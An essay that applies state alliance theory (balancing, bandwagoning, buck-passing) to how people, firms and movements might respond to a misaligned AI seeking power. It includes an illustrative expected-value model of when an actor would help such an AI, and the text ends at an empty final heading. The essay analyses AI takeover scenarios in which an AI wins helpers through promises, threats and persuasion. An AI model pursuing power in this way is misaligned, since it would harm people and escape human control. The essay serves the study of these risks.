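# Applying state alliance theory to people, firms and movements facing an AI that seeks power

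## What alliance theory says about states

Alliance theory, a branch of international relations, studies how governments choose sides when one state grows strong or aggressive enough to endanger the rest. They can oppose the most threatening power by building up their own strength or by joining others against it, which scholars call balancing. Or they can side with that power, out of fear or for gain, which is called bandwagoning. Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes borrow the theory, whose founders never considered AI, to ask whether people would unite against an AI that was visibly gaining power over humans or side with it. Does anything scholars have learned about states help to answer that?

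The AI considered here is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. People fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Governments would have choices to make before that point, and so would many smaller actors: individuals; firms, including the companies that build and host the systems; and movements that pursue a political aim, some of them armed factions. A helper is any person or group that knowingly assists an AI against other humans.

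The political scientist Stephen Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, asks whether aggression gets easier with each conquest or whether resistance grows faster. If most actors balance against a threat, an AI's first visible successes would lead more of them to oppose it, but if most bandwagon, the same successes would bring it helpers and every gain would make the next one easier.

Statesmen have mostly believed that states join whoever is winning. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) gives several examples. The count-duke of Olivares, chief minister of Spain, warned in 1635 that if Milan, Flanders or Germany were lost, the rest of the monarchy would follow. Dean Acheson told the American cabinet in 1947 that a Greece under Russian control would affect Turkey, Italy, France and all of Western Europe. Academics have traditionally held the opposite view, that states ally against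 whoever is winning. Mistakes in either direction can do serious harm. As Walt recounts, France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join in, but Austria-Hungary stayed neutral. Japan's leaders thought their pact with Germany and Italy would deter the United States, but it stiffened American resistance.

### Balancing against threats

The case for expecting states to balance rests on two arguments, both made in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (Walt, 1985). The first is about survival. A state that joins the dominant power has to trust it to stay benevolent, and has given up the means to respond if it doesn't. The state is safer among allies too weak to dominate it. The second is about influence. The more vulnerable side needs a new member more, so a new member has more influence there.

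Walt's larger contribution, in *The Origins of Alliances*, was to argue that states balance against threat rather than power alone. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist he built on, had expected them to line up against the strongest state because under anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, nobody else would protect them from it. Walt identifies four sources of threat: aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability, and how aggressive other governments believe a state's intentions to be. Aggregate power is the sum of a state's resources, and proximity matters because a neighbour can do more harm than a distant state.

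The theory needed changing because states do not simply oppose the strongest power. If they did, the coalitions against Germany in the two world wars and the American coalition in the Cold War should not have grown so large. *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) compares the two sides in each case. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9% of world industrial production, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria. The Allied share reached 51.7% after Russia dropped out and the United States joined. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and Russia outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to 1. Early in the Cold War, the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%, yet the American coalition was still the larger one, with more than three times the national product of the Soviet coalition when Walt wrote.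 Walt's explanation for the world wars is that Germany, though ultimately weaker than its enemies, behaved more dangerously.

Considering intentions makes the theory more accurate but can also make it circular. Anyone can look up steel output, but an analyst has to infer intentions, and one who infers them from the neighbours' reaction will always find that the neighbours reacted to a threat. Walt concedes that threat is hard to measure and answers that power is too, which is true but doesn't remove the risk of circularity.

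His main evidence is Middle Eastern diplomacy between 1955 and 1979, which Slantchev (2001) traces phase by phase in a review of *The Origins of Alliances*. Egypt's case shows the mechanism well. In 1955 Iraq sought regional leadership through the Baghdad Pact, a treaty with Britain and several neighbours. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the pact and joined Egypt, under Gamal Abdel Nasser, against it. Nasser's victory made him a greater threat to his neighbours than Iraq had been. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan, with American encouragement, broke with Egypt and sided with Iraq. When Egypt and Syria merged the next year, Jordan and Iraq formed a federation in response. By 1962 Nasser's propaganda war on the surrounding regimes had isolated him. The first effective Arab alliance against Israel formed only in 1973, after his death had ended Egypt's attempt to dominate the others.

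Walt concludes from all his cases that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning. He also found that the regional states cared little about the global contest between Washington and Moscow and allied in response to threats from each other. This matters when applying the theory to an AI, because a firm or a faction may have a nearer enemy than the AI.

A second group of cases covers Turkey, India, Pakistan and Iran, a weak state bordering the very strong Soviet Union. In early 1946 Soviet troops were still in Iran after the British and Americans had left, and a rebel government held the province of Azerbaijan. The Iranian prime minister, Qavam, first tried conciliation. He made an oil agreement with Moscow that was tied to a Soviet withdrawal, and in August he invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into his cabinet. In October he threw them out and prepared to retake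 Azerbaijan. Until then, American help had consisted largely of advice to rely on the United Nations. An offer to sell a few million dollars' worth of military equipment came at the end of the month, after the break. Some historians credit the American ambassador's private urging with the change of course, while Walt treats the earlier concessions as probably tactical. Either way, an observer would have classified Iran's position as bandwagoning in August and balancing in November, so the classification of a choice can depend on when it is observed.

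Walt does expect states to bandwagon under some conditions, which Slantchev lists. A weak state may bandwagon because it adds little to a defensive coalition but can still anger the threatening power. A state may also bandwagon because it has no available allies. Timing matters too, since states balance in peacetime to deter an aggressor, or early in a war to defeat him, and drift toward the victor once the result looks certain. States that bandwagon hope the threatening power will moderate its aims toward those who give in. In 1955 and 1956 Jordan, a vulnerable kingdom whose population Nasser could stir up, accepted his leadership under intimidation. It left the alliance within about a year, once it had an alternative.

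Walt argues that shared belief matters less than any of these factors. States with similar political systems ally somewhat more often, but mostly when they feel fairly secure. Under pressure they take the allies they can get. *Victims of Success?*, Davis's research report for NATO, gives the standard examples: republican France signed a defensive alliance with Tsarist Russia in 1894, and the Western powers fought beside Soviet Russia against Hitler. A shared ideology can even divide governments if, like pan-Arabism, it calls for a single movement under a single leader, because they then have to settle who will lead.

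Two studies give ideology more weight. In *Unity in Action*, Lebovic (2004) returned to the Middle East with two databases of recorded acts of conflict and cooperation, one covering 1948 to 1978 and the other 1966 to 1993. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which actors' behaviour moves together. He reports that Israel's principal adversaries were more united than divided into the 1970s, and he attributes this to Arab nationalism, which limited what an Arab leader could be seen to do. A defender of Walt could reply that uniting against Israel is also balancing, but the leaders still had to decide which threat came first, and their beliefs seem to have influenced that decision. Davis looked at the victorious great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945. Balance-of-power theorists expect such coalitions to break up as the victors begin to fear each other's strength. Davis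 found that only the Second World War coalition came close to fitting this pattern, and where disputes after victory did end an alliance, he blames political and ideological differences. Ideology may therefore be a better guide to who stays in an alliance than to who joins one.

### Siding with the winner for gain

Schweller thinks well of Walt's evidence but objects to his definition of bandwagoning as alignment with the source of danger. In ordinary English that is closer to capitulation, since people who climb on a bandwagon usually do so because they like where it is going. Walt's definition leaves out bandwagoning for profit, in which a state under no threat freely sides with the expected winner to share its gains.

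The omission affects the results because Walt examined states that faced a significant external threat, and profit-seekers can hardly appear in such a sample. Schweller borrows an image from an earlier theorist, Arnold Wolfers, of people inside a burning house. Nearly all of them run for the exits, so we learn very little from them about how people choose when there is no fire. Walt's finding that balancing predominates therefore applies to threatened states and does not show what other states do.

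European history has many cases of the missing kind. Before he attacked the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV of France bought the support of most of the powers that had previously opposed him. Charles II of England got £225,000 a year and a promise of territory around the mouth of the Scheldt, and Sweden left the alliance against France and joined France. Napoleon enlarged Bavaria, Baden and Württemberg at the expense of smaller German states, and they joined him willingly. Mussolini declared war on France in 1940, when France was already losing, and Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945. Neither was mainly seeking security. Schweller calls the smaller predatory states jackals, after the animals that follow a lion to its kill.

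He adds that the lion is sometimes already stronger than everyone who might oppose it, so it doesn't need the jackal's help. Instead, it rewards the jackal for promising to stay out of the opposing coalition. Hitler let Italy, the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria share in his conquests on these terms, and by 1941 he dominated Europe.

Schweller argues that states behave differently depending on what they want. States satisfied with the existing order will make large sacrifices to keep what they have, and they balance. Dissatisfied states, which he calls revisionist, are drawn to whichever rising power promises to change the order. He even claims that compatible political goals matter more in choosing allies than any imbalance of power or threat, so he disagrees with Walt about ideology as well as bandwagoning. He also allows for a third motive besides greed and fear of a particular state.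 When war is coming and both sides look equally dangerous, a state may join the stronger one to avoid being on the losing side.

Schweller believes that bandwagoning is much more common than Walt allows, because balancing requires large sacrifices and bandwagoning usually requires few. His evidence consists of selected episodes from the 1490s to 1945, which show that states bandwagon but not how often. However, Walt found that economic and military aid by itself does little to draw states into alliances, and Schweller accepts this. The two findings may be compatible, since a shipment of arms is a much smaller prize than a province, but the limits of bribery remain unclear.

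By 1813 Russia, Prussia and Austria had joined Britain against Napoleon, which usually counts as a success for balancing. Schweller points out that these same states had tried to bandwagon with France, some for years, but Napoleon attacked even his own allies and neutrals, so they had no choice but to balance. If Schweller is right, a power that treated its followers decently would meet much less resistance than Walt's rule implies.

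### Leaving the fight to others

States that agree about a threat and want it stopped may still leave others to oppose it, which is called buck-passing. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes two motives. A state may want to avoid a burden that others seem ready to bear, or it may hope to come out stronger while its rivals weaken each other. When German troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some leaders in both countries could also hope that Germany and Russia would fight each other to exhaustion. Meanwhile, the aggressor deals with its opponents one at a time.

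In 1914 the same great powers had done the reverse. Each had tied itself so closely to its allies that when one marched the others followed, which Christensen and Snyder call chain-ganging. Waltz had said that a system with several great powers is prone to both errors, but they object that a theory able to account for any policy and its opposite explains neither. They add one variable, the belief about whether attack or defence has the advantage. Before 1914 governments wrongly believed that attack had the advantage and would bring a quick victory. An ally left alone might be defeated within weeks, so nobody dared to stand aside. In the 1930s they believed, again wrongly, that defence had the advantage. They expected a long and ruinous war in which their allies would hold out, so letting someone else fight first seemed safe and likely to save their own resources.

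So the amount of buck-passing should depend on how fast people think the other defenders could fall, and on whether there is anyone to pass the buck to. Waltz had argued that when there are only two great powers, neither can leave the job to its small allies, because they could not do it. Walt also warned that too much confidence in allied support encourages free riding, so a country can fail to balance because it has too many allies as well as too few.

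Buck-passing is easy to mistake for bandwagoning or waiting. When Stalin signed his pact with Hitler in 1939, he may have been bandwagoning to turn an attack elsewhere, or passing the buck by leaving France and Britain to do the fighting. Schweller thinks the two are virtually indistinguishable in such cases. A state that waits helps neither side until the outcome is clearer, and may not expect anyone else to confront the threat for it. Buck-passing and waiting look alike from outside, and a tally of only balancing and bandwagoning has no category for either. *Revisiting Responses to Power Preponderance*, a paper from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, criticizes scholars more generally for treating balancing and bandwagoning as nearly the only strategies.

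### How far the balancing rule holds for states

The historian Paul Schroeder made that complaint most forcefully. In a 1994 article he described what he called hiding, in which a threatened state ignores the threat, declares itself neutral or tries to avoid notice until the danger passes. On his reading of European history since 1648, states often hid or bandwagoned, and tended to turn to balancing after other courses had failed.

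Schweller reports an objection from Robert Kaufman, another political scientist, that the democracies appeased Hitler and armed slowly in the 1930s. The period should have been an easy case for Walt's theory, since Germany was dangerous and the states around it had every reason to combine. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds this answer convincing, and it fits a theory in which perceived intentions are part of the threat. It also means that states can balance very late, after the aggressor has already taken much of what it wanted.

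Other critics looked at threats inside the state. Steven David, who studied alliances in the Third World, noticed that many rulers there had more to fear from a coup or a rebellion than from a foreign army. Such a ruler may side with a hostile foreign power to deal with enemies at home, which David calls omnibalancing. Schweller regards this as consistent with Walt, since the ruler is still opposing the most dangerous threat to his survival, but someone who counted only the foreign alignment would classify the ruler as bandwagoning.

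The most systematic challenge is that whether states balance depends on the kind of power that is rising. Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) examined coalitions over the last five centuries and found that states often formed them against leading powers on the European continent, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. As power at sea became more concentrated, balancing coalitions grew fewer and smaller, and states allied with the leader more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Their earlier paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), reports that even on land, great powers balanced systematically only against leaders close to hegemony in Europe.

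David Blagden, then a doctoral candidate at Oxford, disputed the explanation in an exchange with them. He argued that the difference owes as much to geography, because the leading sea powers were insular, according to *David Blagden publishes debate on alliance theory and sea power*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. An island state has trouble invading its neighbours, whatever its intentions. Both explanations can be true, and they lead to the same caution, that a power can become enormous without provoking a coalition if others do not expect it to take what they hold. An AI has no territory bordering anyone's, and the evidence from states cannot show whether people would see it as a continental army or as a distant trading fleet.

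All these cases come from a few centuries and mostly from one continent. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The balance of power in world history* adds studies of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. Rome came to rule the whole Mediterranean. In China, the kingdom of Qin had conquered its last rivals by 221 BC, after centuries of competition among many states. These outcomes rule out the version of the theory in which a balance always re-establishes itself, although the victims may have formed coalitions that lost. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that a scholar who reviewed four books on the subject found the stronger variants of the theory inconsistent with the evidence but saw a case for keeping a weak one.

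The evidence supports a narrower rule than the textbook one. There is good evidence that states balance against a land power that is close to dominance, threatens its neighbours and is openly hostile, provided its opponents still have allies and time. Outside those conditions the evidence is mixed, and much of the disagreement comes from how scholars chose and labelled their cases.

### Five predictions to test

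Stated so that they can apply to a person, a firm or a movement as well as to a state, the main claims are these:

1. Threatened actors balance. Most actors who face a power that is strong, close, able to attack and apparently hostile will oppose it, and more of them will do so as the threat grows.
2. Weak actors bandwagon more. An actor sides with the threatening power more readily if its own help would add little to the opposition and the power could easily punish it.
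3. Near-certain victory draws joiners. Once one side looks sure to win, actors who had opposed it or stood aside move toward it, some for safety and some for a share of the gains.
4. Actors pass the buck. Even those who want the threatening power stopped leave the cost to others, especially when they believe that the others can hold out without them.
5. Ideology counts for less than threat. In serious danger, actors ally with people whose beliefs they dislike, and shared belief alone does not keep them on the same side.

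## What a state has that a person, firm or movement lacks

Alliance theorists studied governments, so their predictions may not hold for a person or a firm, even when reworded to fit. A government has sovereignty, which is final authority over a territory and its people, with no higher authority to obey or appeal to. It also has an army, and the side a large government chooses can decide who wins a war. Most people have none of this, though they can do some things a government cannot, such as move to another country. Some of these differences would change how an actor responds to an AI that seeks power, but others matter less than they seem to.

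### Moving a theory from one level to another

A level of analysis is the kind of unit a theory explains, such as a person, an organisation, a state or the system of states. In *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations*, Singer (1961) complained that scholars in his field changed levels without noticing. They explained one event by the international system and the next by a pressure group or an individual, whichever was convenient. He called this vertical drift.

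Singer thought that every level of analysis distorts something, as every flat map of the globe does. A theorist who studies the whole system can see coalitions form and dissolve, but has to assume that states are much alike and tends to ignore what happens inside them. This is often good enough to predict roughly how states will behave under a certain pressure, but not to explain what inside them produces the behaviour. A theorist who studies one state at a time can ask what its leaders wanted, but may exaggerate how much it differs from the others.

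Governments may balance partly because they employ general staffs and diplomats to look for threats years ahead. A person has no general staff, so people might not balance. But if governments balance simply because they are in danger, people in danger may do the same. The record of coalitions fits both explanations, so it doesn't establish whether actors other than states would balance.

In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war by whether they blamed human nature, the internal character of particular states, or anarchy. The usual argument for balancing belongs in the last group. It assumes that states have no protector, whereas most people have one as long as their government functions.

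A later paper on Singer's problem, *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"* (2007), distinguishes how to study something from what to study. Someone who uses the history of great-power coalitions to predict what individuals would do in an AI takeover has switched from studying states to studying people, but kept an explanation designed for states. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Levels of Analysis and the Changing Ambitions of a Discipline* warns that people who are unclear about their level can easily cherry-pick their evidence. An optimist about human unity can cite the coalition that defeated Napoleon, and a pessimist can cite the individuals who collaborate with any invader. These examples are compatible, because a state can balance against an enemy while some of its citizens help that enemy. In 1946, for example, the Iranian government ended up opposing the Soviet Union, while the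 rebel government in Iranian Azerbaijan had Soviet backing.

### Waltz's exception for leadership contests

Waltz limited his prediction that actors balance. In chapter 6 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he contrasted competition among states with a contest to lead a political party. Candidates and their supporters form coalitions to stop one another until one candidate looks likely to win. Then nearly everyone joins that candidate, including former opponents. Waltz considered this sensible because even the losers can gain something from the victory, and losing does not endanger their security.

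He expected the reverse among states. When one coalition of states defeats another, the weaker members of the winning side are at the mercy of the stronger ones, so no great power wants another to emerge as leader. Secondary states that are free to choose join the weaker side, provided it can become strong enough to deter an attack.

In this passage, whether actors balance or bandwagon depends on whether losing would endanger them, not on whether they are states or people. By that test, an AI takeover resembles the contest among states, because the losers could not rely on being safe afterwards. Nor could those who had helped the AI, since they would be like the weaker members of a victorious coalition. Waltz's reasoning, taken alone, implies that people who understood what was happening would resist.

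But people act on what they believe is at stake. A company that adopts an ever more powerful AI system because its competitors have done so probably thinks it is in something like the leadership contest, in which siding with the winner brings rewards and choosing badly means a few poor years. If the system turned out to be misaligned, the company would have sided with the threatening power before it knew there was a threat. It would not have been a helper, since it did not act knowingly, but it could have done as much for the AI as a helper would.

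Firms raise a further difficulty, because Waltz modelled his states on firms. He borrowed from microeconomics, which explains markets by the choices of separate buyers and sellers. Firms create a market by competing, though none of them intends to, and the market then limits what each can do. Waltz argued that states produce an international system in the same unintended way. Just as economists assume that firms seek profit, he assumed that states seek at least to survive.

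An analyst who applies Waltz's conclusions about states to firms is therefore reversing his analogy. Waltz needed states to resemble firms only in competing with no one in charge. His prediction that states will balance also depends on their having to be ready to protect themselves by force, whereas firms rely on the police and the courts. Economists also don't generally expect small firms to ally against the largest one. Small firms may instead copy it, supply it, sell themselves to it or leave the market. The analogy is therefore not evidence that firms balance, and only studying how real firms behave can settle whether they do.

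Waltz also thought that states learn how to behave through competition, since those that do badly suffer and others imitate the successful. He remarked that few states die while many firms do, which suggests that bad strategies disappear faster in markets than in world politics. No such process could prepare anyone for an AI takeover, because humanity would go through one at most once.

### Which of the theory's assumptions still hold

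Waltz's argument assumes that no higher authority protects the actors, that each acts as a unit, that each wants above all to survive, that only a few actors matter, and that those few can defend themselves. All five assumptions are simplifications even for great powers. For people, firms and movements, some fail badly, while one or two hold better than they do for states.

People and firms nearly always have a government above them. It can forbid them to help an AI, punish them if they do, or take over a firm's data centres for the common defence. It also gives them an excuse to do nothing, since dealing with such threats is the government's job. Movements vary more. A campaign group is subject to the law like anyone else, but an armed faction that holds territory may have to protect itself much as a small state does.

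But the assumption could come true during a takeover. If an AI disabled or captured governments, people and firms would be in anarchy for the first time, without an army or any practice in forming alliances. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Hobbes pointed to civil war to show how people live after losing a peaceful government they were used to. An analyst may therefore have to treat the same person as a citizen one month and as something closer to a very weak state the next.

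Alliance theory assumes that each party chooses as a unit, and a person fits this assumption best. People hesitate and have divided loyalties, but one part of a government can sign a treaty while another part sells secrets, and a person can't be divided in that way. Singer suggests that we first credit ourselves with conscious purposes and then project them onto the organisations we belong to. A firm has a board and a chain of command, yet its employees can leak, refuse or resign, and an engineer may help an AI that the firm has decided to shut down. Movements have the least control over their members and often split over this sort of decision. The philosopher Simon Goldstein treats humanity as one party when he models a war between humans and AI, which makes the problem tractable but leaves out the people who might change sides.

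Waltz argued that a state must survive to achieve any other goal it has. Most people also value staying alive very highly, and Hobbes lists the fear of death first among the passions that incline men to peace. But people die for their children, their comrades and their religion, some of them after long thought. A firm's owners want it to make money, so they will sell it to a larger company if the price is high enough, and will consider its disappearance a success. A movement may dissolve because it has achieved its cause, and its members may prefer to see it destroyed rather than let it give up that cause. People and movements that care about something more than survival are harder to frighten into bandwagoning than states, but may be easier to win over if the AI can deliver what they want.

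People differ from great powers most in how many actors matter. Waltz had in mind a handful of states, each strong enough that its choice changed the outcome and visible enough that the others could respond to it. There are about eight billion people, and hardly any of them could change the outcome alone. Opposing a threat also protects those who do nothing, so in a large population each person has a reason to leave it to others. Firms are numerous too, but only a few build the most capable AI systems or own the large data centres that run them. Those few could watch and respond to one another's moves roughly as great powers do. Small states are closer to people in how little each can change the outcome, which is one reason Walt expected weak states to bandwagon more readily.

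Lastly, a state can balance without allies, by raising taxes and building weapons. A person can do little of this kind alone. Learning to shoot or storing food doesn't make someone a counterweight, so a person can balance only by joining others. Firms have no armies, but some control things an AI would need, such as computing power, electricity, bank accounts and network connections, and can withhold them. An AI that depended on human suppliers would be more exposed to a firm that cut it off than to many governments with tanks, though this advantage would shrink as the AI became less dependent. A movement can organise strikes or sabotage, and some movements have weapons.

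### Why states are harder to kill than people

The comparison between people without a government and states without a superior comes from Hobbes, and writers have argued about it since. He reasoned that men are roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought this equality leads to mistrust, because nobody can feel safe while others are able to attack him. It is therefore reasonable for each person to subdue as many others as possible before they do the same.

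Individuals who join with others in the same danger are balancing, as states do. Hobbes says that someone who defends good land alone should expect others to unite and take it. So he was sure that people could form coalitions, but he doubted that their agreements would last without a power able to enforce them.

Hobbes then says that kings, because they are independent, live in constant suspicion of one another, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He compares them to gladiators with weapons drawn. But he adds that kings protect their subjects' work this way, so the misery of lone men does not follow. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* likewise argues, in reply to critics, that the threat to people's existence drops once they have formed a state, and that Hobbes never drew a strict parallel between persons and states. *The Domestic Analogy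 Revisited*, Grewal's essay in the Yale Law Journal, attributes a good deal of misreading of Hobbes to too much emphasis on that parallel.

The parallel is called the domestic analogy, and its best-known critic is Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations. *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* quotes Bull's definition of it as the argument that since individuals need a common power over them to live in peace, states must need one too. Bull rejected it. According to Lee's (2010) summary, he held that states are less vulnerable to attack than individuals and that great powers are much less vulnerable than small ones. Hobbes's remark that the weakest person can kill the strongest might begin to apply to states only with nuclear weapons.

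Spinoza, a younger contemporary of Hobbes, pointed out that a person has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, while a commonwealth can keep guard throughout. A state can also lose a battle or a province and go on fighting while its diplomats look for allies. Several coalitions against Napoleon failed before one succeeded. Balancing takes time, and a state can usually survive long enough to attempt it. A person under direct threat may have only minutes, and will often submit for that reason alone, even if he would have chosen otherwise with a year to prepare.

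An AI system that runs in many copies would be more like Spinoza's commonwealth than his man, since it wouldn't sleep or grow old, and destroying one copy would not end it. Hobbes's secret plot by the weakest would then be much less reliable. Hobbes's equality holds between humans, and the comparison gives no reason to expect it between a human and such a system.

The domestic analogy reasons from persons to states. Applying alliance theory to persons reverses it, and Bull's objection still applies. According to *Class on Hedley Bull*, a set of lecture notes, his central claim is that anarchy has no single set of consequences. Even if lone individuals without government live in disorder, clans in a stateless society may keep order because they share a culture and feel bound to one another. If governments had failed, people's behavior under an AI might therefore depend on whether they were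 alone or belonged to something like a clan, a question the history of great powers does not address.

Bull notes in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981) that individuals submit to a common government partly because they need a group large and lasting enough to resist attack from outside. Mankind has never had an outside enemy, and he calls this one of the classic obstacles to its political unity. A misaligned AI could be that enemy. Hobbes's argument would then seem to favour a single human alliance, which is also what the most hopeful users of alliance theory expect.

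Bull then imagines a less hopeful case, in which a new Alexander is close to ruling the whole world and other governments can no longer protect anyone. He thinks a person who followed Hobbes would seem bound to submit. Hobbes allowed subjects to submit to a foreign conqueror once their lives were in his hands, and gave them no particular reason to prefer their own ruler to a foreign one. Statesmen have justified resistance by appealing to the balance of power or the independence of nations, but Bull finds neither idea in Hobbes, for whom individuals want protection and take it from whoever can provide it.

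Both results follow from the same premises, but they differ because governments can still protect people in one case and not in the other. Hobbes's argument for submitting also depends on the conqueror being willing to protect those who submit, and a misaligned AI might not be. Someone who expected to die either way would have no Hobbesian reason to give in. The argument also assumes that people care only about preserving themselves, and many who have resisted conquerors clearly cared about other things.

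### What it means for each to lose

"Survival" covers quite different events. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Of the 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, 66 died, about 50 of them violently. Very few of the violent deaths came after 1945, which she attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has supported. States between two rivals were the most likely to die.

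Roughly a third is more than Waltz's remark that few states die would suggest. However, Fazal's count includes some deaths that were peaceful and others that were later reversed. East Germany ended in 1990 by joining West Germany under a treaty. The Soviet Union absorbed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three were independent again in 1991. A government can also go into exile and wait for its allies to win. Most important, the citizens of a dead state usually go on living, though they may hate their new rulers. The officials who decide whether to balance have more to lose from conquest than many of the people they govern.

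A firm can fail with less harm than a state can. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and employees can find other jobs. Bankruptcy law often allows the business to continue under new owners, and General Motors kept selling cars throughout its 2009 bankruptcy. A firm can also sell itself before it fails, or move to another country. These options make its managers willing to take risks that a foreign minister would avoid.

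Movements can outlast their organisations. The Polish authorities banned the trade union Solidarity in the early 1980s and imprisoned many of its leaders. It continued underground, and in 1989 its candidates won nearly every seat they were allowed to contest. A movement can also go into exile, merge with another or reappear under a new name, although some end when their members give up.

Death is permanent, so an individual faces the worst possible loss. But an individual has more ways to escape than a state, firm or movement, because a person can flee, hide, keep quiet, or surrender and change sides again later. People also have limited lifespans, while a state may last indefinitely. An old man who expects to live ten more years may therefore give less weight to a distant danger than his government does, unless he worries about his grandchildren.

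Nearly all of these exits depend on something outside the contest that still works. A refugee needs another country, a bankrupt firm needs a court, a government in exile needs an ally that has not lost, and someone who surrenders needs a victor who wants living subjects. An AI takeover might leave no such place or institution. If so, the firm's manager and the refugee are as exposed as the state, though they may act as if they were safer because they formed their habits where failure is survivable.

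### A model of the choice to join

This small model uses invented numbers and is only meant to illustrate how these differences work together. An actor can either join the AI, which here means helping it, or wait.

- *p* is the chance that the AI wins if the actor waits.
- *d* is the amount by which joining raises that chance.
- *L* is the loss to anyone the AI does not spare if it wins.
- *R* is the reward the AI has promised to those who join.
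- *q* is the chance that it keeps the promise, spares the joiner and pays the reward.
- *S* is the punishment that a joiner suffers if the AI loses.

An actor who waits loses *L* with probability *p*, so the expected result is −*pL*. If the actor joins, the AI wins with probability *p* + *d*. The joiner then gets *R* with probability *q* and otherwise loses *L* like everybody else. If the AI loses, the joiner suffers *S*. The expected result of joining is

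(*p* + *d*)[*qR* − (1 − *q*)*L*] − (1 − *p* − *d*)*S*.

Subtracting the result of waiting and rearranging gives the condition under which joining is better:

(*p* + *d*)*q*(*R* + *L*) − *dL* > (1 − *p* − *d*)*S*.

The first term is the value of the promise, which includes the reward and the avoided loss. The second, *dL*, is the extra danger the actor creates for itself by making the AI's victory more likely. The right side is the expected punishment.

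Suppose *L* = 100, *R* = 20, *S* = 60 and *q* = 0.1, so the AI is nine times as likely to break its promise as to keep it. For an ordinary person, *d* is practically zero and the condition becomes 12*p* > 60(1 − *p*), so joining is better once *p* exceeds about 0.83. Now suppose a powerful state's help would raise the AI's chance by 0.2. Even at *p* = 0.8, where that help would make the AI's victory certain and remove any risk of punishment, the promise is worth 12 and the expected loss from the added danger is 20, so the state never joins.

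The quantity *d* is pivotality, or how much one actor's choice changes the probability that a side wins. With these numbers, any actor whose help adds 0.12 or more to that probability will never join. The state and the person differ in this calculation only in *d*. They would behave alike if the state were tiny and had no influence on the outcome, or if the person controlled something decisive.

Pivotality also changes as the contest goes on. Once *p* passes 0.8, nobody can add 0.2 to it. If the state's help could still make victory certain, it would add only 0.1 at *p* = 0.9. The danger created by helping would then amount to a loss of 10, against a promise worth 12, and the state would join. The model therefore reproduces the late rush to the winner that Walt observed among states, without assuming that anyone has become greedier or more afraid.

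The contrast between the two actors depends on how little they trust the promise. The table shows how high *p* must be for joining to be better, with *L*, *R* and *S* unchanged.

| Chance that the AI keeps its promise (*q*) | Help adds nothing (*d* = 0) | Help adds 0.05 | Help adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | never | never |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.85 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

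When *q* is 0.5, the powerful state joins the AI slightly earlier than the person does. It trusts the AI enough that its main risk is ending up on the losing side, and its own help reduces that risk. In this model, powerful actors are therefore a safeguard only while they distrust the AI. An AI that could persuade others to trust it would gain most by persuading powerful actors.

A larger catastrophe also makes joining more attractive to the person and less attractive to the state. If *L* doubles to 200 and *q* stays at 0.1, the person joins once *p* exceeds 0.73 instead of 0.83. He cannot prevent the disaster, only try to escape it, and a small chance of escape is worth more when the disaster is larger. For the state at *p* = 0.8, the value of the promise rises from 12 to 22, but the danger it creates by joining rises from 20 to 40, so joining becomes an even worse choice. In general, a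 larger *L* favours joining when *q*(*p* + *d*) is greater than *d*, meaning that the actor's chance of escaping through the promise exceeds the chance of disaster that its help adds.

Public warnings that a takeover would be far worse than people imagine could therefore strengthen a government's refusal to cooperate while giving a frightened and powerless person more reason to seek the AI's favour. But if the warnings also convince him that the AI would spare nobody, so that *q* is zero, he never joins, however large the catastrophe.

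Punishment matters a great deal to actors without influence. If the authorities catch only half of those who help, the expected punishment falls from 60 to 30 and the person's threshold drops to about 0.71. If there is no punishment, any chance of an AI victory is enough for the person to help. That is a reason to be careful with the result, because almost nobody would join a murderous side merely because they faced no punishment.

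The model leaves out conscience and counts only the actor's own loss. If half of what a person dreads is the death of family and friends whom the AI's promise does not cover, the threshold rises to about 0.90. The model also uses the same *L*, *R* and *S* for the state and the person, although one can hardly imprison a state. It takes *q* as given, although a winning AI might have more reason to reward some helpers than others, or no reason to reward any.

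It omits the option of opposing the AI, so it cannot show whether anyone would balance. A person who cannot raise the AI's chance of winning usually cannot lower it either, and would need a reason to resist other than the effect of resisting. It also omits any penalty for refusing. An AI that could already harm people might threaten those who waited, which would make joining attractive at a lower *p*. On the other hand, an actor who may join later has a reason to wait and see how the contest develops, unless the AI rewards only those who join early.

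The largest simplification is that *p* is fixed while the actor decides. In practice nobody would know *p*, and people would estimate it partly by watching one another. A thousand people might each join the AI believing that one more helper makes no difference, and together raise its chance of winning by more than any of them would have accepted.

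## How numbers change the choice

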